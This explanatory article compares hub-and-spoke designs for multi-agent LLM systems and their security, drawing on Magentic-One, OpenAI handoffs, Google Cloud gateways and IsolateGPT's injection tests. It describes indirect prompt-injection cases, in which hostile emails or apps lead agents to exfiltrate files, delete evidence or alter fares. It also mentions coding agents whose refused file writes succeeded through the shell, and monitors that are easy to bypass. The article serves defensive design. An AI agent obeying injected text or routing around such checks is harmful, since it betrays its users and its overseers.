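# Hub-and-spoke architectures for multi-agent LLM systems, and the security trade-offs of routing every message through a central hub

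## What is a hub-and-spoke system of language-model agents?

A hub-and-spoke system of language-model agents is a group of AI programs, called spokes, that work on a task together and communicate only through a central component, the hub. The hub may read a message, and may change it before passing it on or block it entirely. Centrally organised systems are among the most widely used designs in practice, according to *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agents that behave inconsistently. They interest security researchers because every message passes through the hub, which makes it a good place both to guard the system and to attack it.

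### Agents, tools and prompt injection

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer lets it repeatedly call tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, open a file or run a program. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of recent emails about an event saved to a file. The model calls a search tool, reads the results, fetches the messages it needs, and calls another tool to write the file. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a chatbot, which can write a travel plan, with an agent, which can buy the tickets. The survey also observes that agents are becoming specialised, so one task often needs several agents, which need a way to communicate.

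The model reads from its context window, the text it can take in at one time. The window holds the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier conversation and whatever the tools return. Nothing in the window reliably separates instructions from other material. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that a single model reads everything, from the developer's instructions and the user's wishes to files and tool results, and cannot distinguish one source from another.

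Prompt injection exploits this with text that the model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model, as when a customer persuades a support assistant to ignore its rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in an email, web page, document or tool result, and an agent later reads it while working for someone else, who may never see it. Indirect injection is the greater concern once agents exchange messages, because one agent's output becomes another's input.

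Agents need some of the instructions that arrive from outside, so a system can't simply filter them all out. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise a software issue, finds that it depends on a second issue, and sensibly summarises both. Agents also have to change their behaviour in response to tool documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish an injection from a useful adjustment by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Both can be hard to establish from the text alone.

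### Star, chain, tree and mesh

A hub-and-spoke system, also called a star, has one central agent, and the other agents communicate through it. Other arrangements include the chain, where each agent passes its output to the next; the tree, where a chief agent splits the task among subordinates, who may split it further; and the mesh, where any agent may message any other. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), the specialists in the star take instructions only from the central agent and return results only to it, while each agent in the mesh sees a list of the others and may delegate to any of them.

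The usual argument for a hub-and-spoke system starts by counting links. A system of *n* agents needs *n* links if each agent connects only to a separate hub, but *n*(*n* − 1)/2 if every pair of agents has its own link. Ten agents therefore need 10 links with a hub or 45 without one, and a hundred agents need 100 or 4,950. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) uses this difference in growth to argue for its own hub-and-spoke design.

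| Shape, with ten agents | Links | Longest route between two agents | Effect of losing one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | Through eight other agents | A loss in the middle cuts the chain in two |
| Tree | 9 | Depends on the branching | Losing a parent cuts off its branch |
| Star with a separate hub | 10 | Through the hub | Losing the hub cuts off everyone; losing a spoke costs only that spoke |
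| Full mesh | 45 | Direct | The remaining agents can still reach one another |

Counting connections somewhat overstates the hub's advantage. A star reduces the number of places where messages must be checked, but somebody still has to judge the same number of relationships between agents. Ten agents make 90 ordered pairs of sender and receiver, and a hub that decides whether the email agent may ask the file agent for a document needs a rule for that pair and another for the reverse. Each message between spokes also crosses two links where a mesh would use one, and a single component has to handle all the traffic.

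The star's other weakness is that destroying its central node ends communication between all the end stations, as Paul Baran noted in RAND's *On Distributed Communications*, his 1964 study of networks that could survive an attack. The study also noted that real networks tend to mix star and mesh. Agent systems do too. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines a hybrid type with a central agent and a limited number of links between peers, and *Topology Matters* (2025) includes a star with an added ring that links neighbouring spokes directly. A guard at the hub of either system does not see the messages that spokes send each other over these direct links.

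Even a pure star diagram doesn't fully describe how information flows through a system. *MESA* (2026) points out that a declared network shape specifies only which messages are possible, while routing at run time determines which of them affect the final output. The diagram also omits side channels, which are routes for agents to exchange information outside the hub. For example, two spokes have a side channel if they can both write to the same folder.

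### Three jobs for a hub

A component is called a hub because of its position, whatever work it does. *BusMA* (2026) distinguishes hubs that manage from hubs that route. If we add rule enforcement, a hub may have three jobs: relaying messages, deciding which agent does what, and blocking what the rules forbid. One program can do all three, but the jobs need different mechanisms and fail in different ways.

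Suppose an assistant consists of an email agent, a file agent and a calendar agent. The user asks it to answer a colleague's message, attach the budget and propose a time to meet. The inbox also holds a message from a stranger, with an indirect injection that asks for confidential documents. (The example extends one from Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, where a hostile email leads to the theft of files from a cloud drive.)

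The hub could be a relay, which is ordinary program code that forwards messages by fixed rules and contains no language model. The agents then do the planning among themselves. When the email agent sends the file agent a request for the budget, the relay checks its table, finds that the email agent is allowed to write to the file agent, and forwards the request. The relay never interprets a message's wording, so the wording cannot affect whether the relay forwards it. But this also means the relay cannot distinguish the budget request from one that the stranger's email provoked, so it forwards both.

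An orchestrator is a language model in the hub. It splits the user's sentence into subtasks, assigns them and reads the replies. According to *InconLens*, it then decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. It may also be able to override the other agents' answers. An orchestrator could notice that confidential documents have nothing to do with arranging a meeting. But it could also obey the stranger, because the email agent's report puts the stranger's words into the orchestrator's context window. The consequences would then be wider than if only the email agent had obeyed. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, says the orchestrator has decision authority over the whole collaboration, and *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) warns that a compromised orchestrator can influence many agents downstream.

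A gateway sits between the agents and the mail server, file store and calendar service. It typically holds the passwords, so that the agents need not, and logs each call. The hubs in *IEMAS* (2026) similarly check identities, control admission and keep accounts. A gateway with a rule against sending attachments outside the company would stop the stranger's theft at the last step, even if the injection had worked on every model before it. But the gateway has little information about the purpose of each call. This user routinely opens confidential files and sends mail, so those calls alone don't indicate a theft. The same rule would also block the real task if the colleague works at another firm. An intruder who takes over the gateway gets the credentials for all three services.

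So a claim that "the hub" protects a system is hard to assess until one knows which of these hubs it means.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a single checkpoint that nothing can bypass comes from the early 1970s, when the United States Air Force commissioned a panel to work out how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel worried about legitimate users who might write programs to subvert the operating system. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user or program may do. The list is in effect a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions in the cells. A hub for agents needs much the same table, with agents as rows and both agents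 and tools as columns.

Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because altering it destroys its protection. The system must always invoke it, and any program that is allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself meet the other two conditions. The mechanism must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

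These conditions were hard to meet even then. Anderson applied them to GCOS III, an operating system of the period. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson judged far too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times. Anderson also remarked that concentrating data and control in one place makes a computer an unusually attractive target, and the same is true of a hub.

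*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, including complete mediation, least privilege and economy of mechanism. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should distrust any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check. A hub takes this shortcut if it approves an agent in the morning and forwards its messages for the rest of the day without checking again. Least privilege means that each program and user works with the smallest set of permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from an error or a break-in. A calendar agent, for example, should not have the mail password. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, because a flaw that opens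 an unwanted access path does not show up in normal use and has to be found by inspecting the code line by line.

Another of the eight principles, least common mechanism, counts against hubs. Under this principle, designers should minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, because every shared part is a potential path for information between them. A hub is shared machinery by definition. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so the conflict does not rule hubs out, but it does mean that the hub is the part that most needs review.

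### Can a hub with a language model meet the conditions?

Whether the system always invokes the hub depends on how its parts are connected, not on whether the hub contains a language model. Ensuring that it always does is hard. In experiments on widely used coding agents, Li and colleagues found that a file write refused by the file tool succeeded through the command shell. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposal for an operating system for agents, states that its guarantees hold only if its own adapters are the only routes to models, tools and storage. The guarantees would fail if an agent already had credentials or direct access to the file system.

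The first problem is resistance to tampering. Text alone can change what a model does, without any change to its code, and the hub exists to receive text from agents that may be hostile. Li and colleagues found that one of the coding agents' safeguards, a permission monitor built on a language model, received text controlled by the agent it was supervising. They conclude that rules written into a model's prompt satisfy none of Anderson's conditions.

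No one can verify a language model in the sense that Anderson intended, either. People can test it, but his panel thought testing proved little. "Tiger teams", who tried to break into systems on their owners' behalf, could reveal flaws, but when they found none, the system's security remained unknown. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests. The figure is an illustration, not a measurement. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attackers should do better than that, since they can search for wording that works. Christodorescu and colleagues think it is perhaps impossible to build provable defences on such a component.

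Designers still have a reason to want a model in the hub. Anderson assumed that somebody could write the list of permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that an agent's proper permissions depend on what the user has just asked for, so they change with each request. Program code that checks the recipient's address on an email cannot easily determine whether the user meant that person to have the budget.

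Recent proposals differ on whether to trust the language model. *Kairos* (2026) treats the agent and its model as untrusted and places its monitor outside them, where it checks only the effects that leave the agent's enclosure. *AgentKernel* includes two language-model checkers in its trusted part, but lists reducing its reliance on them as a priority. The hub's security therefore depends largely on which of its jobs the model performs. An orchestrator that plans the work while separate code enforces the rules can make a bad plan without breaking the rules. If the model's judgement is the only check, the model is the reference monitor and has to meet all three conditions.

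## Where are central hubs used, and which messages do they carry?

The best-documented hubs organise work, and most contain an orchestrator. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, sorted 84 papers and systems by how they arrange their agents. These included 18 centralised and 13 hierarchical designs, compared with 8 based on debate and 4 swarms. Zhang chose them for a survey of training methods and warns against treating the counts as a measure of the whole field.

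Such hubs differ in several ways that matter for security. A model or fixed code may choose who receives each message, and the hub may pass on full transcripts, summaries or pointers to files. Hubs also differ in which component holds the credentials and whether agents can exchange anything outside the hub.

### Microsoft's Magentic-One and its successor

Magentic-One is a Microsoft system for open-ended tasks on the web and in files. Its orchestrator directs four specialists: WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer opens documents, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, which has no language model, executes the programs it receives. *Magentic-One* (2024) suggests that this division makes decisions easier for the models, because the orchestrator only has to pick a specialist, which then picks from its own short list of actions.

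The orchestrator keeps two records. The task ledger lists the facts in the request, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses, followed by a plan that assigns steps to specialists. At every step, the orchestrator records in the progress ledger whether the request is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should go next, and what instruction to give that agent. A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. In the paper's experiments, once the counter exceeded two, the orchestrator considered what had gone wrong, revised the task ledger and plan, and made every agent clear its context before starting again.

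Clearing the agents' contexts removes a misleading web page, but anything the orchestrator has copied from that page into the task ledger remains.

The specialists receive only part of the record. When *AgentX* (2025) ran Magentic-One alongside its own design, every agent got the fact sheet and the plan, and each agent passed the next its reflections on its tool results rather than its entire context window. *SentinelAgent* (2025), a paper on anomaly detection, describes the ledger as a collective memory that all the agents can access. In the original Magentic-One paper, the orchestrator writes the ledgers. Letting the specialists write to them too would create a side channel.

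Microsoft's *Magentic-One* page still labelled the system experimental in July 2026, but its design is now part of a supported product, Microsoft's Agent Framework. Microsoft presents this framework as the next generation of AutoGen, on which it built Magentic-One. Microsoft calls the design Magentic in the new framework, and it became stable in both Python and .NET in July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026). Developers supply their own specialists, and they can cap the number of rounds and resets or require a person to approve the plan before work starts. Microsoft cautions that the pattern's performance outside the original four-specialist design is untested.

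Magentic has the same architecture as group chat, a simpler pattern in the framework. Microsoft describes group chat as a star whose orchestrator broadcasts each agent's reply to all the others, so that every agent has the full conversation before the next turn. The spokes have no direct links, but each reads everything it would read in a mesh where every agent messaged all the others. If the email agent in the earlier example quoted the stranger's message, the file and calendar agents would both receive it.

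The developer decides whether a model or ordinary code picks the next speaker in a group chat. Code can take the agents in turn, but it can also respond to what they write. One of Microsoft's samples ends the conversation when the reviewer's message contains the word "approve", so "I cannot approve this" would also end it. The wording of a message can therefore determine what happens next even when the hub has no language model.

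In Microsoft's samples, the manager and all the specialists also share one client, with one credential, for the model service. That credential gives access to models, not to anyone's mail, but an administrator can't tell from the credential alone which agent made a particular call.

### Lead agents and subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Research, a feature of the assistant Claude that searches the web, Google Workspace and other connected services. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). It creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its task. Each subagent searches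 in its own context window and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and orders more research if necessary. A separate agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources.

The lead agent had to give its subagents detailed instructions. When it told them only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

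The subagents filter pages for the lead agent, so it does not have to read most of them. This reduces its exposure to hostile text, but it also leaves the lead agent without an independent view of a page that a subagent has misreported. As Anthropic described the system in June 2025, the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish. It could not redirect them while they worked, and they could not coordinate with one another.

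Anthropic adopted the design for performance. On its own research test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic says multi-agent systems succeed mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem, and its own system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The test did not include a mesh using the same number of tokens, so the result is no evidence that the hub itself produced the gain.

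The same pattern has since spread to larger jobs. Zhang describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as having a lead agent that sends subtasks to built-in or user-defined subagents and combines the results. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained the orchestrator of its Kimi swarm to decide when to create subagents. Moonshot reports up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps for version K2.6, but nobody has independently reproduced these figures. The company has also previewed groups in which the hub would have to deal with agents from other vendors.

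### Agents as tools, and handoffs

CallSphere's *Hybrid Agent Orchestration* describes two ways for one agent to involve another in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents. A developer can offer an agent as a tool, which another agent calls like any other function to get a result back. In a handoff, the first agent transfers control of the conversation to the second.

When an agent uses other agents as tools, they form a star around it. In the email example, a main agent would get the colleague's message from the email agent and the budget from the file agent, then write the reply itself. Developers who use LangGraph, another agent framework, usually call this central agent a supervisor. With handoffs, the email agent could pass the whole conversation to the calendar agent, which would then continue with the user directly. The email agent could not review what happened after that.

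By default, OpenAI's library gives the next agent the entire previous conversation. A developer can reduce this with an input filter, a function that rewrites the history before the next agent reads it. The library includes a filter that removes tool calls. That filter could keep the raw text of a hostile email from the next agent, though the first agent's account of the email would still get through. A filter can also change what the next agent reads while leaving the session history intact, so an investigator who later read that history could wrongly assume the next agent had seen all of it.

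A handoff system still has a kind of hub. The SDK's runner, which is ordinary code inside the developer's application, carries out every handoff, so the developer can add a check there. But the system has no orchestrator that stays in control after a handoff.

By September 2026 developers could also have OpenAI run the hub through its hosted Agents API, which runs the agents, coordinates them and saves their progress. OpenAI describes the Agents SDK as suited to developers who want control over deployment, storage and approvals. With the hosted version, tools may still run in the customer's application or connect through OpenAI's service, so choosing it can move some credentials to OpenAI along with the hub.

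### Google Cloud's hub for many tenants

Google Cloud's reference architecture uses a hub mainly to keep a company's business units, or tenants, separate. Each tenant runs agents with their own tools and data. A retailer, for example, might have one customer-service agent for electronics and another for home goods, each with its own manuals and return policies. Every tenant has an isolated cloud project, which serves as a spoke. The hub has a routing part, which receives requests, and a governance part, which manages permissions, logs and monitoring.

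When a request arrives, security filters check for conventional attacks, and a screening service called Model Armor checks for prompt injection. The portal then verifies the user's identity and device, finds the user's tenant in a registry, and forwards the request to that tenant's agent. Because the destination depends on the user's identity, clever wording cannot send the request to another department. Inside the tenant's project, Model Armor masks restricted data and checks for injections again. The agent checks the user's permissions, retrieves the facts it needs, and drafts an answer, which Model Armor screens before it goes back.

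The electronics agent and the home goods agent don't need to exchange messages in this flow. Its hub connects people with agents, unlike the hub in Magentic-One, which connects agents with one another.

Google Cloud recommends a separate, least-privilege identity for each agent, and a policy that stops that identity from reaching other tenants' resources. The policy applies even if a prompt injection has taken over the agent's model. A central manager controls the access tokens and keys for outside services, so developers do not have to put them in an agent's code or prompt.

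Screening at both the hub and the tenant adds delay and cost, and Google Cloud suggests running Model Armor only in the routing hub as a cheaper option. This would leave a gap for indirect injection, because documents that an agent fetches from its own tenant's data store do not pass through the hub. The hub would miss any hostile text in them until it had influenced the agent's answer.

### MCP, A2A and what a gateway can inspect

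The agent in that architecture reaches its data store through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers tools with descriptions. The model chooses a tool from the descriptions, the application sends the server the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) carries requests between agents. The receiving agent does the work with its own model and tools and returns an answer.

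A gateway can usually check an MCP call more precisely than an A2A request. An MCP call to an email tool has a recipient field, and the gateway can enforce the earlier rule against sending attachments outside the company by reading that field alone. An A2A request might be a sentence asking another agent to "sort out the budget with Priya". The gateway can verify who sent it and who will receive it, but it has to interpret the sentence to determine the task. It also can't see which tools the second agent then uses, unless those calls pass through a gateway too.

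Google Cloud's Agent Gateway handles both protocols. Administrators can configure it to block any outgoing connection that no policy allows and to check that the target agent or tool is in an approved registry. Model Armor can inspect tool calls and their results for leaked data and injections. The gateway also authenticates incoming callers and screens their prompts.

Besides controlling access, the registry lets administrators review tools before agents can connect to them. This review matters because tool descriptions enter the model's context. Anthropic found that bad descriptions could send agents "down completely wrong paths" even when nobody intended harm, and an attacker who controlled a description could do this on purpose.

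A gateway that reads every MCP message still can't observe activity outside those messages. If the tool is a command shell, like Magentic-One's ComputerTerminal, the gateway can read the command but can't observe everything the resulting program does.

Companies must also decide where to put the MCP servers. Google Cloud recommends a separate server in each tenant's project for sensitive data, which means more servers to maintain. For common systems such as expenses or human resources, it suggests one shared server, which must receive the identity of the user behind each request and apply that user's permissions. If the shared server used its own broad permissions instead, an agent in one department could obtain another department's records through a valid call.

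### The designs compared

| Design | What chooses the recipient | What passes through the hub | Where credentials sit | Exchange outside the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magentic-One* | Orchestrator | Facts, plan and instructions; agents' reports | Set-up code handled website logins in one benchmark; no general rule given | Files on a shared computer |
| Group chat, Microsoft | Fixed code or a model | Full conversation, sent to every agent | The application; samples share one model credential | Depends on the tools |
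| Research, Anthropic | Lead agent | Instructions out; findings or file references back | Not specified | Stored files, if subagents use them |
| Agents as tools, CallSphere | Calling agent | Requests and results | The application, for tools that it runs | Depends on the tools |
| Handoffs, OpenAI | Current agent | Full conversation, unless a filter cuts it | The application, for tools that it runs | Depends on the tools |
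| Many tenants, Google Cloud | Fixed code, from the user's identity | Screened requests and answers | Central manager for outside services; separate identity for each agent | Tool calls within a tenant; shared servers |

### Messages that go around the hub

Magentic-One lacks complete mediation despite its star shape, because the specialists share a computer and can exchange files on its disk. *Magentic-One* illustrates its design with a request for a survey of recent AI safety papers. The orchestrator tells WebSurfer to download the papers and FileSurfer to open them. The papers pass from one specialist to the other through the disk, bypassing the orchestrator. If one contained an injection, FileSurfer would read it before the orchestrator could check it. FileSurfer cannot alter files, which limits what it could pass on through the disk, but ComputerTerminal can run programs that create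 files and can install software that the team uses later.

Anthropic similarly recommends that subagents save some results, such as code, reports or charts, in external storage and give the lead agent only a reference. Each retelling can lose information, which Anthropic compares to a game of telephone, and copying a long output through several conversations uses many tokens. These are good reasons, especially for code, because a summary can't replace the program. But an orchestrator that forwards a reference may not have read the file it is approving, and unless the storage prevents changes, the file could change before another agent opens it.

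Designers can keep the efficiency and recover much of the control by making the storage enforce its own rules. It would check which agents may read or write each file, scan new files for injections, and lock each file once the hub approves it. The storage would then also have to meet Anderson's conditions.

After a handoff, a message can also go unchecked even though it stays within the hub's code. Suppose a developer instructs a reception agent never to reveal account details, and that agent hands a customer to a billing agent. The runner carries the conversation as intended, but the billing agent follows its own instructions rather than the reception agent's. A rule in the runner, or in a gateway that both agents must use, would still apply after the transfer.

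## How does a hub keep untrusted agents apart?

A hub can control messages between agents only if the agents have no other way to communicate. IsolateGPT is a research system that Wu and colleagues first posted in 2024 and presented at the NDSS computer security conference in February 2025. It runs each agent in a separate computer process with its own language model, and the agents can communicate only through a hub. Wu and colleagues call this design a hub-and-spoke architecture.

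The agents in IsolateGPT run third-party apps, such as a connection to an email account or a ride-hailing service. An app consists of a plain-language description, which the model reads to learn what the app does, and usually some web addresses the model can use to call it. An ordinary assistant loads all its apps into one context window, so text from one app can change how the model treats another.

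Wu and colleagues compare this with the history of web browsers, which eventually came to run different sites in separate processes. Apps for language models are harder to separate because they cooperate a lot, and in ordinary language.

### What the design assumes

The attacker in IsolateGPT's threat model can put a malicious app in the system's store, trick the user into installing one from elsewhere, or get hostile content into an honest app, for example by sending an email. The attacker wants to control other apps or the language model, or to steal data from other apps or the system's memory. The design is also meant to limit accidents. For example, a model that has collected someone's medical history for a doctor's appointment might pass it to a travel app that asks vaguely for personal information.

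Wu and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, the system's own software or the language models, although prompt injection can still manipulate the models. They do not trust the apps or anything the apps read.

IsolateGPT leaves attacks within a single app out of scope. If a hostile email takes over the email agent that reads it, IsolateGPT tries only to stop the attack from spreading to the file agent. The compromised email agent could still omit a message from its summary of the inbox or misreport what a colleague wrote.

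The design also depends on somebody reviewing each app's description and message formats before the app enters the store. This review may not cover an app that the attacker persuades a user to install from elsewhere.

### Inside the hub and the spokes

IsolateGPT's hub has an operator, a planner and a memory. The operator receives the user's request, consults the planner and the memory, starts the spokes, and relays every message to and from them.

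The planner is a language model that reads the request, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the available apps, then decides whether the request needs an app. If so, it picks a primary app to handle the request and any secondary apps that may have to help. When several apps could be the primary one, the operator asks the user to choose.

The memory records the user's interactions with every app. It gives the planner context and finds the data an app will need. The operator may pass this data to the app only with the user's permission. A language model helps maintain the memory by summarising old conversations and extracting facts from them.

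Each spoke serves one app and has its own operator, language model and memory. The model receives the request from the hub, plans the steps and uses the app to carry them out. The memory covers only the user's dealings with that app. An injection that takes over the email agent's model does not directly affect the file agent's model, because the two share no context window. The models may still share a weakness. Every model in the tests was GPT-4, so a message that compromised one spoke would probably have compromised another if the hub had delivered it (a common-mode failure).

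Some spokes, called "vanilla" spokes, have no app. They answer general questions and combine results when a request needs several apps that have no reason to exchange data, as when a user compares the fares of two ride-hailing services.

Only the operators, in the hub and in the spokes, work without a language model. Wu and colleagues designed them this way to make messages follow fixed rules and to reduce the risk of prompt injection where text from untrusted apps passes through.

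The version distributed by LlamaIndex, an open-source framework for building such systems, has the same division. Its set-up code gives the planner a language model, but gives the operator only the tools and a user identifier. For each request, the LlamaIndex code reads the memory, has the planner make a plan, and has the operator carry it out. It then stores the answer in the memory. The planner reads the memory when the next request arrives, so any text from an app that appeared in the answer can reach the planner then.

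*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes a second language model in IsolateGPT's hub. According to the paper, the system keeps only a list of apps from the planner's output, and an "execution manager" with its own model reads each app's result and chooses what to do next. The difference may be partly one of labels, since a vanilla spoke also has a model that reads the results of several apps. Either way, at least one model that coordinates the work reads app output, even though the operator has no model.

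Keeping the spokes apart also depends on the operating system. IsolateGPT runs the hub and each spoke as separate processes, as the Chrome browser does with websites. It restricts the system calls each process can make and caps its processor time, memory and file sizes. A process can read and write only the files it needs, so two spokes should not be able to exchange files through a shared disk, the way Magentic-One's specialists can. Each app can send network requests only to its own web domain. Two apps from one developer could still exchange data on that developer's servers if the user has allowed both to send data there.

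The whole system has about 6,000 lines of code, mostly Python. That is plausibly small enough for people to review, as Anderson's third condition requires, but the count excludes the language models and the LangChain framework it is built on.

### One request in six steps

Suppose a user asks the assistant to email John Doe a file called annual_report.pdf from a cloud drive. The hub's planner picks the email app as the primary app and the cloud drive as a secondary one. The hub's operator starts an email spoke and gives it the request. The email spoke's model makes its own plan, which requires a file the spoke cannot access.

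The hub gives every spoke a list of the functions that apps can provide, so that the spoke's model can request help. The list covers apps in the store whether or not the user has installed them. A malicious app therefore can't use it to learn which apps the user has installed, information that could help identify the user.

The two spokes then exchange messages under what Wu and colleagues call the inter-spoke communication protocol:

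| Step | Route | Contents of the message | User's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email spoke to hub | Temporary identifier; function wanted (retrieve a file) | Required |
| 2 | Hub to email spoke | Temporary identifier; format for the request; format for the response | Not required |
| 3 | Email spoke to hub | Temporary identifier; function; the request itself (annual_report.pdf) | Required |
| 4 | Hub to cloud-drive spoke | The request | Given at step 3 |
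| 5 | Cloud-drive spoke to hub | Temporary identifier; the response (the file) | Required |
| 6 | Hub to email spoke | The response | Given at step 5 |

The operators send and receive all these messages. The email spoke's model helps fill in the request at step 3, and the cloud-drive spoke's model uses its app to fetch the file at step 5. Neither model can send anything to the other directly. Once the file arrives, the email agent can finish the message. The user must then approve sending it, because sending an email cannot be undone.

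The temporary identifiers let the hub track which spokes it has connected, so an app can't claim a collaboration the hub didn't set up. They also hide each app's name from the other. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an app might still guess its partner's identity from other clues.

The formats restrict what each message may contain. An app must declare the type of data that each of its functions accepts and returns, and the operators at both ends check messages against that declaration. The operator drops a malformed request without involving the user. These checks work well for dates and whole numbers but do much less for free text, because they can confirm only that the message is text, and an injection is also text.

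### The hub's plan and the user's consent

Wu and colleagues argue that no automatic detector of hostile instructions is foolproof, so they ask the user to screen for those the formats can't block. The hub helps by comparing each collaboration request with its initial plan. If a spoke asks for an app that wasn't in the plan, the permission dialog shows a warning.

In an example from Wu and colleagues' conference talk, a user asks for a summary of the latest email, and the hub plans a single search of the mailbox. The email contains instructions to fetch a file of social security numbers from the cloud drive. When the email agent requests that file, the dialog shows that the request does not match the plan. The hub made its plan before anyone opened the email, so the email could not have influenced it.

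The check is less useful when the user's task needs both apps. In the earlier example, the user wants the budget attached to a reply while a stranger's email asks for confidential documents. The hub would expect the email agent to contact the file agent. As the paper describes it, the comparison covers which apps take part, so a request for the wrong file would probably bring up an ordinary dialog with no warning, and the user would have to notice that the file name was wrong.

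Users can permit one app to contact another once, for a session, or permanently. Permanent permission reduces the number of dialogs, which makes a tired user less likely to approve everything, but it also lets an app that later turns hostile keep contacting the other without asking. IsolateGPT therefore never accepts permanent permission for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or buying something. Both the apps and the store's reviewers can declare which of an app's actions are irreversible.

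Wu and colleagues call this permission model preliminary and see isolation as a prerequisite for permissions. A rule about what the email agent may ask of the file agent can't be enforced reliably if both work in the same context window. In *Traditional computer security principles can help develop secure agentic systems*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, Umar Iqbal, one of the developers, describes the system as a foundation for further work on access control.

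### Four staged cases

Wu and colleagues staged four situations to compare IsolateGPT with VanillaGPT, a system they built with the same features but no isolation.

In one test, a user compared fares from two ride-hailing apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride. Quick Ride was malicious and instructed the model to add $10 to Metro Hail's fare. VanillaGPT followed the instruction. In IsolateGPT, the instruction reached only the model in Quick Ride's own spoke, and the system reported both fares correctly without requiring a decision from the user. However, Li, Mallick and colleagues later inflated the rival's fare through the malicious app's output.

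Another case used LangChain's connections to Gmail and Google Drive. A hostile email instructed the model to send out sensitive documents, then delete both that email and the one it had sent. VanillaGPT sent the documents and deleted both emails. IsolateGPT stopped the attack at the permission dialog. Here the protection did depend on the user refusing permission, which the tester is instructed to do when reproducing the experiment.

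No attacker took part in the other two cases. In one, a user who had told a health app about recent heart surgery later booked a flight, and VanillaGPT included the surgery in the booking. IsolateGPT also tried to share the old data with the travel app, but it needed the user's permission first. After the user refused, the travel app reported that it lacked the details it needed, and the user had to enter them manually. In the last case, a fiction-writing app instructed the model to be imaginative, while a symptom checker instructed it to be objective. When asked about fatigue and persistent pain, VanillaGPT mixed a story with a diagnosis, while IsolateGPT ran only the symptom checker.

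### The test with 1,598 attacks

For a larger test, Wu and colleagues used *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 1,054 cases in which a tool returns hostile text while an agent is working on a harmless request. The cases cover 17 tools that users call and 62 that attackers try to reach. Zhan, Liang and colleagues found that the ordinary version of the attacks succeeded 24% of the time against an agent running GPT-4. An enhanced version, with added wording that presses the model harder to obey, nearly doubled that rate.

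Wu and colleagues used the enhanced version and added 544 attempts to steal data from the system's own memory. They presented their results in February 2025 but ran all 1,598 attacks on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is several generations old. Researchers still use the original 1,054 attacks. *AgentCap* (2026), a paper on checking agents' tool calls, ran them against GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

| Attack | Number | VanillaGPT: attack succeeded | IsolateGPT: permission dialog appeared |
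|---|---|---|---|
| Control another app | 510 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Steal data from an app | 544 | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Steal data from the system's memory | 544 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The last two columns measure different things. On VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks, or about 323, achieved their goal. On IsolateGPT, 7.6%, or about 122, got far enough for the hub to ask the user's permission. The share of all attacks that succeeded on IsolateGPT would range from 0%, if the user refused every time, to 7.6%, if the user approved every time and nothing else stopped them. This is why Wu and colleagues gave their results as ranges in their talk, such as 0% to 15.2% for app-data theft.

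To steal data from an app, an attack typically had to obtain the data and then send it out through another app. On VanillaGPT, about 42% of these attacks compromised the first app, and 81% of those went on to compromise the second, which gives the 34.4% in the table. On IsolateGPT, a dialog could appear when the attack first tried to move between apps. Because VanillaGPT's 34.4% is a rate of completed thefts and IsolateGPT's 15.2% is a rate of detected attempts, the figures don't show that isolation cut the success rate from 34.4% to 15.2%.

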